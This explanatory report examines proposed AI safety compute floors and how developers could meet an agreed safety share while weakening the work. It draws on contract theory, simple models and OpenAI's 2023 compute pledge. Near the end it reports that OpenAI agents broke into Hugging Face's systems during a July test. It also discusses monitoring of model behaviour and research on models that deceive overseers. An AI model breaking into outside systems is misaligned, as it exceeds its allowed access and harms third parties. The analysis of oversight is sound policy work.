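# Meeting an AI safety agreement on paper while lowering the quality of the safety work

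## What a safety share is and what it leaves uncounted

A safety share is the fraction of an AI developer's compute, labor or budget that the developer counts as safety work. Some researchers have proposed that rival developers all keep to a minimum share, so that no company can gain on the others by neglecting safety. A percentage suits such an agreement because it is a single number and because an auditor could in principle check it against records of what each chip was doing. But it measures only the resources used, not the quality of the work. A developer could meet the agreed share with relabeled product work, work done by weak AI models, or projects of little use.

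### How a frontier developer spends its compute

Compute is the computing power of AI chips, which developers use to train models, run them and do experiments. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides the compute of a frontier developer (one that builds the most capable models) into three uses. The first is serving customers, who pay for models to answer questions, write code and do other work. The second is capability research, which makes models more capable. The third is safety research, which makes them less likely to cause serious harm. All three use the same chips, so an hour of chip time spent on safety usually brings in neither revenue nor a more capable model.

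Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion and estimates that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of it. Training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent, and free access to Anthropic's Claude models made up the rest. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared resource and does not disclose how it divides them among these uses. The company also reports that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so extra safety work would have to take compute from something else the company wants to do.

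Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report from September 2026, writes that by Anthropic's own count, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, as did about 12 percent of the compute behind research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted research as capability work when the research advanced safety and capability equally. The figures rest on best-effort labels, as Gan points out, and one week is a small sample.

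That second figure exists because people no longer do every step of the research. An agent is an AI model set to carry out a task of many steps, here research or engineering, largely on its own. In August 2026, by Anthropic's measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. The word has a technical meaning, which Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains: the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with people overseeing it. This is one level below full autonomy on Anthropic's scale. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research and concluded that people still control it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

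AI agents run on chips, so a developer that wants more labor from them runs more copies of a model. As agents take over more of the research, requiring a minimum share of research labor for safety becomes closer to requiring a minimum share of compute. By default, neither rule specifies which model the agents run on.

### The proposals, and whether any of them is in force

A safety floor is an agreed minimum safety share that binds every party. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, which was a safety share but not a floor because the pledge bound only OpenAI.

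In 2024, Bengio and colleagues asked for more than that, calling for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan reports. Budgets also pay for salaries and data, so a developer might spend a third of its budget on this work while devoting a much smaller fraction of its chips to it. "Ethical use" also covers more than safety research in the sense above. Work on the fairness of a hiring tool would plausibly qualify, even if it did nothing about a model that resists its developers' control.

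In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets its requirements as shares of a developer's compute. In the group's worked example, regulators would require developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for open capability research. The main safeguard against cheating would be publication of the safety results. A developer could also donate the safety portion to outside nonprofits. The group would start the safety minimum at perhaps 5 percent, so that the damage would be tolerable even if all of that compute in effect went to capability work, and raise it once the arrangement seemed to be producing progress on safety.

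If research and internal use take about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, then 6 percent of research compute is roughly 4 percent of the total. This estimate is crude, because the two figures cover different periods and one of them measures money. Leaving aside the duty to publish, a 5 percent minimum would require little more than Anthropic already counts as safety work. A 25 percent minimum would require about six times what it counts now, and a company that had to expand its safety work that much in a short time might struggle to do the work well even if it wanted to.

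The newest proposal, dated 17 November 2026, focuses on the share of compute that goes to capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company publish a breakdown of its compute, perhaps every two weeks, and have a third party verify it. In the paper's illustration, capability research takes 66 percent of compute at an unrestrained company and 20 percent at one that is holding back, where 51 percent goes to customers. Any work that improves capability counts as capability work, even if it is safety research. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that if automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk, policy should encourage companies to move resources out of it and into either wider use of existing AI or research that makes the automation safer.

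None of these proposals is in force, and as of mid-November 2026 no known agreement binds rival developers to a safety floor. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies joined in September sets no compute aside for safety research. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly supported slower development that month, but the measures that the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes do not include a safety share, only outside evaluators, common standards and limits on the pace of progress.

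So nobody has yet observed AI developers competing under a safety floor. Evidence on how they would behave has to come from OpenAI's pledge, companies' disclosures about themselves, formal models, and other industries in which competitors have made agreements and then looked for ways around them. This evidence can show that a method of evasion is available, and sometimes that a developer would gain from using it, but not how often developers would use it.

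### Hidden defection

Hidden defection means knowingly meeting the counted terms of an agreement while withholding the effort that the parties meant those terms to secure. If the counted term is a quarter of all compute, the developer spends that quarter on work it calls safety but does the work less well than it could.

Hidden defection differs from open withdrawal, where a developer announces that it is leaving the agreement and its rivals can respond at once. It also differs from failing to deliver the promised share. A developer that promised 25 percent and delivered only 12 percent has broken a counted term, and an auditor with accurate records of chip use could find the shortfall by adding up the hours. That audit would not catch a hidden defector, because it delivers the full share and lowers only the quality of the work.

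Safety researchers with capable agents and a sensible plan will often find nothing, and a developer that funded the attempt has still done what it promised. From outside, though, a year of good attempts that failed can look much like a year of work that nobody expected to succeed, because in both cases the chips ran, the teams filed their reports, and no risk went down. The difference is what the developer knew when it chose the projects and assigned agents to them, which a log of chip-hours doesn't record.

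The word "knowingly" also leaves some cases unclear. Dean and Larsen list misclassified capability work among the attacks on their scheme that worry them most, and they note that it can happen without explicit deception. Suppose a project sits on the boundary between safety and capability, and the company is two points short of its target near the end of the quarter. The team has a reason to label the project as safety, and may well believe the label is right. Under the definition used here, this becomes hidden defection only when someone with authority over the share understands what is happening and lets it continue, but the loss to safety is the same either way.

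Two developers can comply with the same agreement and do very different safety work. Suppose developers A and B each have 100 units of compute and use 40 of them for customers. Their agreement requires a safety share of 25 percent but doesn't say 25 percent of what, so both accurately report 25 percent even though they calculate it differently. Developer A takes 25 percent of its total compute, which is 25 units. It uses them to run agents on its strongest internal model that look for ways the next model might deceive the people overseeing it. Developer B takes 25 percent of the 60 units left after customers, which is 15. It uses 5 to make its coding product more reliable, as it had already planned to do, and 10 to run agents on last year's model that repeat safety tests whose results everyone already knows.

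### What can differ behind the same percentage

Developer B's report conceals four separate things, and a rule that dealt with one of them could leave the rest untouched.

The base is the total from which a developer calculates the percentage. In that July week, the same safety work at Anthropic was 6 percent of research compute and, on the rough arithmetic above, about 4 percent of all compute. "All compute" also needs a definition. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of their capacity from other companies. For such a developer, a share of owned chips could be a small share of the compute it uses.

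A regulator would also have to judge whether the work is safety work at all. The AI Futures Project expects this to be very difficult, partly because the company knows more about its own projects and partly because most research probably mixes safety and capability. In projecting the effects of its 25 percent minimum, the group assumes that even honestly labeled safety research would advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent of compute directly on capability research, which equals the open allocation. The reported share also depends on which categories count as safety. In one sample disclosure from Dean and Larsen, 4 percent of compute goes to research with minimal effects on capability and another 4 percent to classifiers that watch for misuse of deployed models. A developer could report 8 percent by counting both as safety, or 4 percent by counting only the research. Either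 choice seems defensible to rivals and auditors unless the agreement settles it beforehand.

A count of chip-hours doesn't measure how capable the agents are. According to The Indian Express, METR traced the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research largely to AI models that the company had not released. Employees using the most capable of these models estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and people tend to be poor judges of their own productivity, so the ratio deserves little weight, but it is believable that the newer model helps more. If a few months of model development makes such a difference, a developer could keep its newest model for capability research, give safety researchers the previous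 one, and report the same safety share. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, since they may not know that the newer model exists.

Finally, a compute share doesn't measure how useful the projects are. Able agents can do real safety research on questions whose answers would change nothing. Gan argues that testing his model would require knowing the rate at which particular safety work reduces assessed risk, and he does not accept publications or evaluation tasks as the unit of safety knowledge. A developer could also do valuable work that barely raises its share because, as Anthropic acknowledges, some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips.

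Gan's model gives a way to see how much these omissions could matter. In it, safety research builds a stock of knowledge $S$ that lowers the risk of catastrophe at every later date. The stock grows at the rate

$$\dot{S} = \sigma \, y(s), \qquad y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{s/s_0}$$

where $s$ is the safety share, $s_0$ is a starting share of 5 percent, and $\sigma$ is the knowledge that a month of safety work adds at the starting share. Half of the learning at that share needs no dedicated compute (a developer learns something just by studying the models it has deployed), and the other half has diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5 to 25 percent therefore lifts $y$ from 1 to about 1.62, a gain of 62 percent for five times the share.

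A safety floor fixes the safety share $s$ but leaves the quality of the work, $\sigma$, to the developer. If $\sigma$ fell by 38 percent, because of weaker agents or duller projects, learning would return to its level before the agreement, while the developer still reported a 25 percent share. Gan assumed the shape of this curve and did not estimate it from data. If returns to safety compute diminished more slowly, it would take a larger fall in quality to cancel the increase. With no diminishing returns in the compute-dependent half, quality would have to fall by 67 percent. The model also leaves out developers that meet the agreement while lowering quality, since its single developer carries out the regulator's allocation, has no objective of its own and uses its compute in a fully observable way.

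## Why a developer would keep the share and cut the quality

A real developer, unlike the one in Gan's model, has customers to serve and rivals to beat, so it has a reason to cut back on whatever a safety floor doesn't measure. Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts with workers and suppliers, where the buyer can measure some of what it pays for and has to trust the other side for the rest.

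### Paying for the task that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. (The "agent" of the title is the person hired, not an AI model.) One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test doesn't measure.

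In the formal version, a worker divides effort between two tasks, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the burden of the work depends only on the total, $t_1 + t_2$. The employer has a noisy measure of $t_2 $ but none of $t_1$, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. Suppose also that the job is worth nothing to the employer when $t_1 = 0$. With any positive bonus, the worker puts all effort into the measured task, because only that task raises the worker's pay. With no bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work willingly, so a worker on a fixed wage will divide that amount as the employer asks. The best contract of this form therefore has no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

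Under a safety floor, spending chip-hours on safety is the measured task and doing good research is the unmeasured one. The assumption that quality is essential fits well, because safety compute spent on worthless work does not reduce risk. The assumption of a shared supply also fits well, because good safety research and capability research both need senior researchers' attention and access to the strongest models. A compute floor measures neither of these inputs.

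The assumption about pay fits less well. A floor penalizes a shortfall in chip-hours but doesn't reward extra ones, so it gives the developer no reason to use more safety compute than required. The worker on a fixed wage is indifferent between the tasks, but a developer can put whatever it saves on safety research into a better product.

Holmstrom and Milgrom have a second result that fits this situation better. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making competing tasks pay less, and the harder the main job is to measure, the more the employer should restrict outside activities. On that logic, a safety floor would work better with a limit on capability research. But they assume the employer can exclude an activity altogether, as an office does when it bans personal phone calls. Capability research under a safety label is much harder for a supervisor to recognize than a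 phone call.

Under the theory, a floor could also raise quality. If doing more of the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, rewarding the first helps both. A guaranteed supply of chips might have this effect by attracting good researchers and letting them try ambitious experiments. This seems more likely at a company whose safety team is short of chips than at one where it is short of people.

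### Cutting costs without breaking the contract

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should hire a private contractor to run a service such as a prison. The contractor can put effort $e$ into cutting costs, which saves $c(e)$ but lowers the quality of the service by $b(e)$. The contract is incomplete and cannot forbid this, because both sides can see the quality fall but neither can prove it to a court.

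Each unit of effort costs the contractor 1. The best level of cost cutting for everyone together satisfies

$$c'(e) - b'(e) = 1,$$

so the last unit of effort saves just enough to cover both its own cost and the quality it destroys. The contractor keeps the saving while the government bears the whole loss of quality, so the contractor stops where $c'(e) = 1$. Because the savings from further effort diminish, this second point lies at a higher $e$, and the contractor cuts too far. The contractor also does too little to improve quality, since it has to bargain with the government over payment for any improvement and ends up with half the gain.

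The main case is American prisons. A 1990 contract for a prison in Tennessee required that, during the first year, at least 25 percent of the security staff have a year's experience in corrections. Much like a safety floor, this clause set a minimum share of something an inspector could count, and the contract otherwise left the company wide discretion to save money on personnel. At an immigration detention center in New Jersey, the contract specified what types of workers the company, ESMOR, should hire, but ESMOR could comply by hiring guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken the contract's training requirements, so the case combines hidden defection with ordinary breach.

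The statistical evidence is limited. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two public prisons. The state's evaluators rated all three prisons highly and gave the difference little weight because the prisons may have reported injuries differently. Hart and colleagues call the figures suggestive and say no systematic evidence exists.

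Like the contractor, a developer under a safety floor controls everything the agreement doesn't mention. The main difference is that the contractor bears none of the harm from lower quality, while a developer would bear some, but only some, of the harm from a catastrophe that its own model caused. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs, each of which counts a third of the danger that its own speed adds to the industry. That calculation leaves out everyone outside the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. AI developers therefore probably have a weaker form of the contractor's incentive.

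Hart and colleagues expect private contracting to do better where the government can test a product against a specification, as with weapons, or where customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. An AI company's customers can tell when a chatbot gives them bad advice, but they can't easily judge the quality of the company's research on how a future model might deceive its overseers.

### What diverted compute is worth to the developer

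Both results give the direction of the effect but not its size. A small illustrative model, devised for this report, can show how the size depends on the developer's incentives. Its numbers do not come from data.

A developer has 100 units of compute. Customers use 45 of them whatever happens, which leaves 55 to divide among three uses:

- $K$ is capability research that the developer reports as capability research.
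- $D$ is compute that the developer diverts, meaning that it counts the compute as safety but uses it for capability.
- $E$ is real safety research.

The developer's payoff is

$$U = \pi (K + \delta D) + v \ln E.$$

Here $\pi$ is the value of a unit of compute spent openly on capability research. The recovery rate $\delta$ is the value of a diverted unit relative to an open one. It is 1 if the developer can do exactly the capability work it wants and call it safety, and lower if the disguise forces it to choose less useful projects. $v$ is how much the developer values real safety research, and the logarithm makes every doubling of that research equally valuable to it.

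Without a floor, the developer has no reason to disguise anything, so $D = 0$ and $K = 55 - E$. One more unit of safety research brings $v/E$ and costs $\pi$. The developer stops where the two are equal, at

$$E_0 = \frac{v}{\pi}.$$

Suppose $E_0 = 5$. This matches Gan's reference case, in which 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. It is also close to the roughly 4 percent of total compute that Anthropic's figures imply.

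Now add a floor $s$ above $E_0$. The developer counts exactly $s$ units as safety, because any unit beyond that would be worth at least as much in open capability research. So $K = 55 - s$ and $D = s - E$, which gives

$$U = \pi(55 - s) + \delta\pi(s - E) + v \ln E.$$

The first term no longer depends on any choice. An extra unit of real safety research still brings $v/E$, but it now costs only $\delta\pi$, because the compute can no longer go to open capability research. The two are equal at $E = v/(\delta\pi) = E_0/\delta$. If that exceeds the floor, the developer fills the whole floor with real research. Therefore

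$$E^* = \min\left(s, \frac{E_0}{\delta}\right).$$

The table below shows the outcomes with a floor of 25. The last column gives the developer's gain from diverting instead of complying honestly, in units of open capability compute.

| Recovery rate | Real safety compute | Diverted compute | Capability compute, open plus recovered | Gain from diverting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 12.0 |
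| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 37.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 31.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 or less | 25 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

At a recovery rate of 1, the floor changes only the labels. At 0.5, it raises real safety research from 5 units to 10 and also slows capability research. But a floor of 10 would have produced the same 10 units. Raising the floor from 10 to 25 only relabels another 15 units of capability research as safety work, where they are worth half as much. That may please someone who wants slower development, but it adds no safety research.

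As the recovery rate falls, the gain from diverting shrinks much faster than the amount diverted. At a recovery rate of 0.25, the developer still diverts a fifth of its counted share but gains so little that a small risk of embarrassment would probably stop it. A rule that lowered the recovery rate from 1 to 0.5 would remove about three-quarters of the gain. Publishing the results of counted work would tend to lower the rate because, as the AI Futures Project points out, the company would pay for all the compute while its competitors shared the benefit.

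An expected penalty acts like a lower recovery rate. Suppose someone proves the diversion with probability $p$ and the developer then pays a fine $f$ for each diverted unit. A diverted unit is now worth $\delta\pi - pf$, so the effective recovery rate is

$$\delta' = \delta - \frac{pf}{\pi}.$$

If $\delta = 0.5$, an expected penalty of $0.3\pi$ per diverted unit lowers the effective rate to 0.2 and secures the full 25 units. The fine would have to be three times the value of the compute if the chance of proof were one in ten, and thirty times if it were one in a hundred. Hart and colleagues assume that the chance of proving lost quality is zero, even when both sides can see the loss. A flat penalty, the same for one diverted unit as for fifteen, doesn't change the best amount to divert. To deter diversion, it only has to exceed the total gain, which is $2.9\pi$ at $\delta = 0.5$.

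The model holds customer use fixed, but a real developer might not. In his paper on competing labs, Gan requires all three labs to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety and assumes that they do so honestly. They respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, which leaves nothing for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. This response is exaggerated because the labs' payoffs don't include revenue from customers. It still shows that a developer could meet an honest safety share by taking compute from customers instead of from research.

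The value of capability compute, $\pi$, is also constant in the small model. If capability research has diminishing returns, a floor that takes compute away from it makes each remaining unit more valuable, which gives the developer more reason to divert compute. With square-root returns, the recovery rate below which the developer complies in full drops from 0.2 to about 0.155. The model also treats every unit of real safety research as equally good. It leaves out any reputation the developer might build up over several years, and it leaves out capability spillovers, which would reduce how much capability progress the developer gives up by doing real safety research.

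### How the losses multiply

Real safety research can still use weak agents or go to projects that matter little. Effective safety effort adjusts the counted share for all three losses:

$$\text{effective effort} = \text{counted share} \times \text{real fraction} \times \text{agent productivity} \times \text{project value}.$$

The real fraction is the part of the counted compute that goes to safety research at all. Agent productivity compares the research output of the agents doing that work with the output the developer's best agents would get from the same compute. Project value compares the chosen projects with the best ones available. If a developer counts 25 percent of its compute as safety, 70 percent of that is real, the agents are half as productive as the best and the projects are worth half as much, then

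$$25\% \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 4.4\%.$$

The three fractions are invented, but none describes an extreme case. In the small model above, a developer with a recovery rate of about 0.29 would keep 70 percent of the counted share real.

The result is lower than the 5 percent the same developer would have chosen with no floor, provided it would have used its best agents on good projects. A floor can therefore reduce effective effort if the developer responds by spreading the same few good researchers over five times as many chips. Farrell and Shapiro, whose work Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, similarly found that fixing the price in an ordinary contract can be worse than having no contract, because it weakens the incentive to supply quality.

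Because the losses multiply, a single check also has a limited effect. In this example, a perfect check against relabeling would raise effective effort only from 4.4 to 6.3 percent. Removing two of the three losses, so that the only one left is that the agents are half as productive as the best, would raise it to 12.5 percent.

The formula treats the three losses as independent, but they might not be. Any relabeled capability work would probably get the strongest agents, so an average over the whole counted share would overstate how strong the agents on the real safety work are. But a developer with only a few strong agents to spare might put them on its few good projects, which would make the total loss smaller than the formula gives.

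### Why a developer might do more than the floor requires

This assumes the developer would choose to do little safety research. If $v$ were large enough for $E_0$ to exceed 25, the developer would do more than the floor required and have nothing to hide. A smaller $v$ would still be enough for honest compliance. At a recovery rate of 0.5, full compliance requires $E_0$ to reach only 12.5, two and a half times the value assumed above.

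Some people do good work even when nobody measures it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay, and the people who run AI companies may likewise want their safety research to succeed.

Accidents can also cost a company money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Accidents such as toxic output or unqualified legal advice damage those firms' reputations or lead to regulatory penalties. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because its fees don't fully compensate it for the value its safety work creates. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment in the model, though a strict one lowers profits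 and might drive the provider out of the market.

This supports the optimistic case less than it first appears to, because frontier developers that sell access to their models are mostly in the provider's position. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and deals only with smaller errors that more training data can reduce. A developer could respond fully to these market pressures by making its chatbot more polite and reliable while neglecting research on models that resist control.

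Staff could have more influence over that kind of research. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signing a statement takes little effort, and most signatories presumably don't allocate compute. But a developer would have trouble running a large program of fake safety research without some of its researchers noticing. If the developer fears they would quit or speak out, its expected penalty for diversion rises.

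These motives already exist, however, and Anthropic counted only about 6 percent of its research compute as safety in its sample week. A defender of the optimistic case could answer that developers hold back because their rivals do, and that a floor binding everyone would let them do more. Gan's model of competing labs supports part of this answer. In the model, the odds of winning the commercial prize depend only on the differences between the labs' arrival dates, so slowing every lab by the same amount leaves those odds unchanged.

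But a secret head start is worth as much to a lab in the slower race as in the faster one. In Gan's calibration, which he fitted to an assumed research share rather than estimated from data, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three are level. A developer happy to do 25 units of real safety research if its rivals did the same would therefore have to trust them not to take that advantage, and it would have little reason to trust them based on the percentages they report.

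## Choosing the base, the period and the unit of the share

A reported percentage is hard to trust partly because it can mean several things, even when the work behind it is honest. A developer could promise 20 percent of its compute to safety research, use only 1 or 2 percent of its chips for it, and still meet the literal terms of the promise if the wording left open which compute the 20 percent referred to and over what period. It could do this without relabeling any work or choosing bad projects.

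### A fixed promise and a growing stock of chips

Suppose a developer promises 20 percent of the compute it holds today. If its total compute then doubles twice, the promised amount is only 5 percent of the new total, even if the developer uses all of it. More generally, a share $f$ of the starting compute becomes $f/2^n$ of the total after $n$ doublings.

The period is ambiguous too. "20 percent over four years" could mean a fifth of the starting compute in each of the four years. It could also mean a fifth of one year's compute spread over four years, which averages 5 percent a year, and the developer might leave most of that to the end. The table applies these readings to an invented developer that uses 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its use every year, for a total of 1,500 units. Each figure is safety compute as a share of all the compute the developer used in that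 period.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the developer uses that year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the starting compute, every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% of the starting compute, every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 2% of the starting compute for three years, then 14% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

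The most generous reading gives fifteen times as much safety compute as either of the bottom two. In the last row, the developer never puts more than 2 percent of a year's compute into safety, and it still keeps its promise. Growth causes much of the spread, but even without growth, the top two readings would be identical and would give four times as much as the others.

The bottom two rows supply the same 20 units, but those units may not be equally useful. In Gan's model, early safety work protects for longer. When the extra safety compute comes from customers, his baseline plan uses it early, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. Those numbers depend on his calibration. A developer could also have an honest reason to wait, since agents in year four will probably do better research per chip than those in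 year one. But nobody can check a promise due in the last year until that year arrives, and by then the models the research was meant to make safe may already be in use.

A fixed base can be a legitimate choice. It gives a safety team a known number of chips to plan around, and it doesn't force the team to grow as fast as the company's data centers. A developer might also object that it can't sensibly commit to a share of all future compute before it knows how productive safety research will be. Gan tested rules that hold the share constant and found that committing early has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability. That exception may be large, because much safety research also advances capability.

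### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The best-documented case of these ambiguities is OpenAI's pledge of July 2023. The company was starting a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years."

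On the natural reading, "secured to date" limits the base to compute secured by July 2023, so later purchases don't count. But the South China Morning Post wrote of 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years," and its headline put the effort's share at a fifth of the company's compute power. The newspaper's description is close to the top row of the table, while the actual wording fits only the lower three. Leike said at the launch that 20 percent of compute "is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

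The announcement was also vague about who would get the chips. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. It said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models and on misuse, bias and other risks.

In the May 2024 Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team had never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI held in July 2023. His sources were about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who spoke anonymously. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but executives routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer,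 took part in the decisions. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had set clear metrics for the 20 percent. The team didn't know whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The lower three rows of the table show these readings.

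Sutskever and Leike both left that month. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its about 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company, but another said it had been there from the start. In written testimony to the Senate that September, Saunders (2024), a former member of the team, said that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

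Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual resources at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute (quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI #16*). A researcher on the team added that most of this compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips, so the team's share of useful computing power was probably even smaller. The researchers believed that the company was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

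It is unclear what even the 1 to 2 percent is a share of. If it is a share of all the compute OpenAI had at the time, and that total had doubled since July 2023, then the team was getting 2 to 4 percent of the July 2023 compute. That is far below 20 percent a year, but not so far below 5 percent. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it was not behind schedule, and nobody could call the promise broken until July 2027.

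These accounts come mostly from people who wanted more chips than they got, and the two investigations may have shared sources. But Leike and Saunders spoke under their own names, and their complaints fit what the anonymous sources described. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike in a public post and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. The parts of the post that Kahn quotes do not address the 20 percent.

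OpenAI addressed it that summer, after a group of senators wrote to the company. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, they asked OpenAI to describe its steps toward the 20 percent if it was honoring the pledge, and to give the actual percentage if it wasn't. OpenAI replied on 31 July 2024 that it would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research "over multiple years," as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Because it said yes, the request for the actual percentage no longer applied. It also said the commitment had always covered safety efforts across OpenAI, not one team. The next day Altman wrote of "at least 20%" for company-wide safety efforts, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access* (2024). In his post, which NDTV (2024) reproduced, he presented this as what the company had said the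 previous July.

The 2023 announcement supports OpenAI's claim that it expected many teams to contribute, but it supports the rest less well. The purpose had since widened from controlling superintelligent AI to safety research in general, and four years had become "multiple years." Under the wider purpose, OpenAI could count work it was already doing when it made the pledge.

If the reported numbers are right, this was mostly a failure to deliver rather than hidden defection, since most of the chips OpenAI promised apparently never reached the team. The pledge also had no other party for OpenAI to cheat.

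But the vague terms protected OpenAI much as hidden defection would protect a party to a safety floor. Even with perfect records of every chip, an auditor in May 2024 would have had to choose among the pledge's possible meanings before calling it broken. OpenAI had benefited from the announcement since the first day. Leike told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool."

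### What the 2026 figures for compute count

In August 2026, OpenAI again said it was moving resources to safety. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July, and OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. Heath's TIME article *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) described the shift. *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*, in The Deep View, reports that Altman told Heath the slowdown had sent a significant amount of compute and a significant number of researchers to alignment research and monitoring. The Deep View's account gives no percentage, so an outsider can't compare the shift with the 2023 pledge or with any proposed floor.

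OpenAI published a percentage for monitoring, in which automated systems watch what a model does and alert staff to suspicious behavior. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring takes extra compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored," with large differences between kinds of work. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it in training. At that time, the monitoring requirement covered training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of the unreleased Astra model with tools.

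If the monitored work uses a fraction $m$ of all compute, monitoring uses $0.2m$, which is 2 percent of the total when $m$ is a tenth and 10 percent when $m$ is half. Even if all other compute went to monitored work, monitoring would use $0.2/1.2$, or about 17 percent of the total. OpenAI did not disclose $m$, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out.

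People lost track of this base almost at once, as they had in 2023. *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, had a headline about AI companies devoting 20 percent of their resources to alignment, but its text explained that OpenAI was not claiming to spend 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers on alignment.

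According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company was monitoring its frontier models across most internal and external deployment, so the base had grown since August. OpenAI could be using several times as many chips for monitoring and still report an overhead of 20 percent. The overhead could also fall for a good reason, such as a monitor that needs less compute and catches just as much. To count monitoring toward a safety floor, the parties would need to know its share of total compute, and they would first have to agree that monitoring current models counts as safety research.

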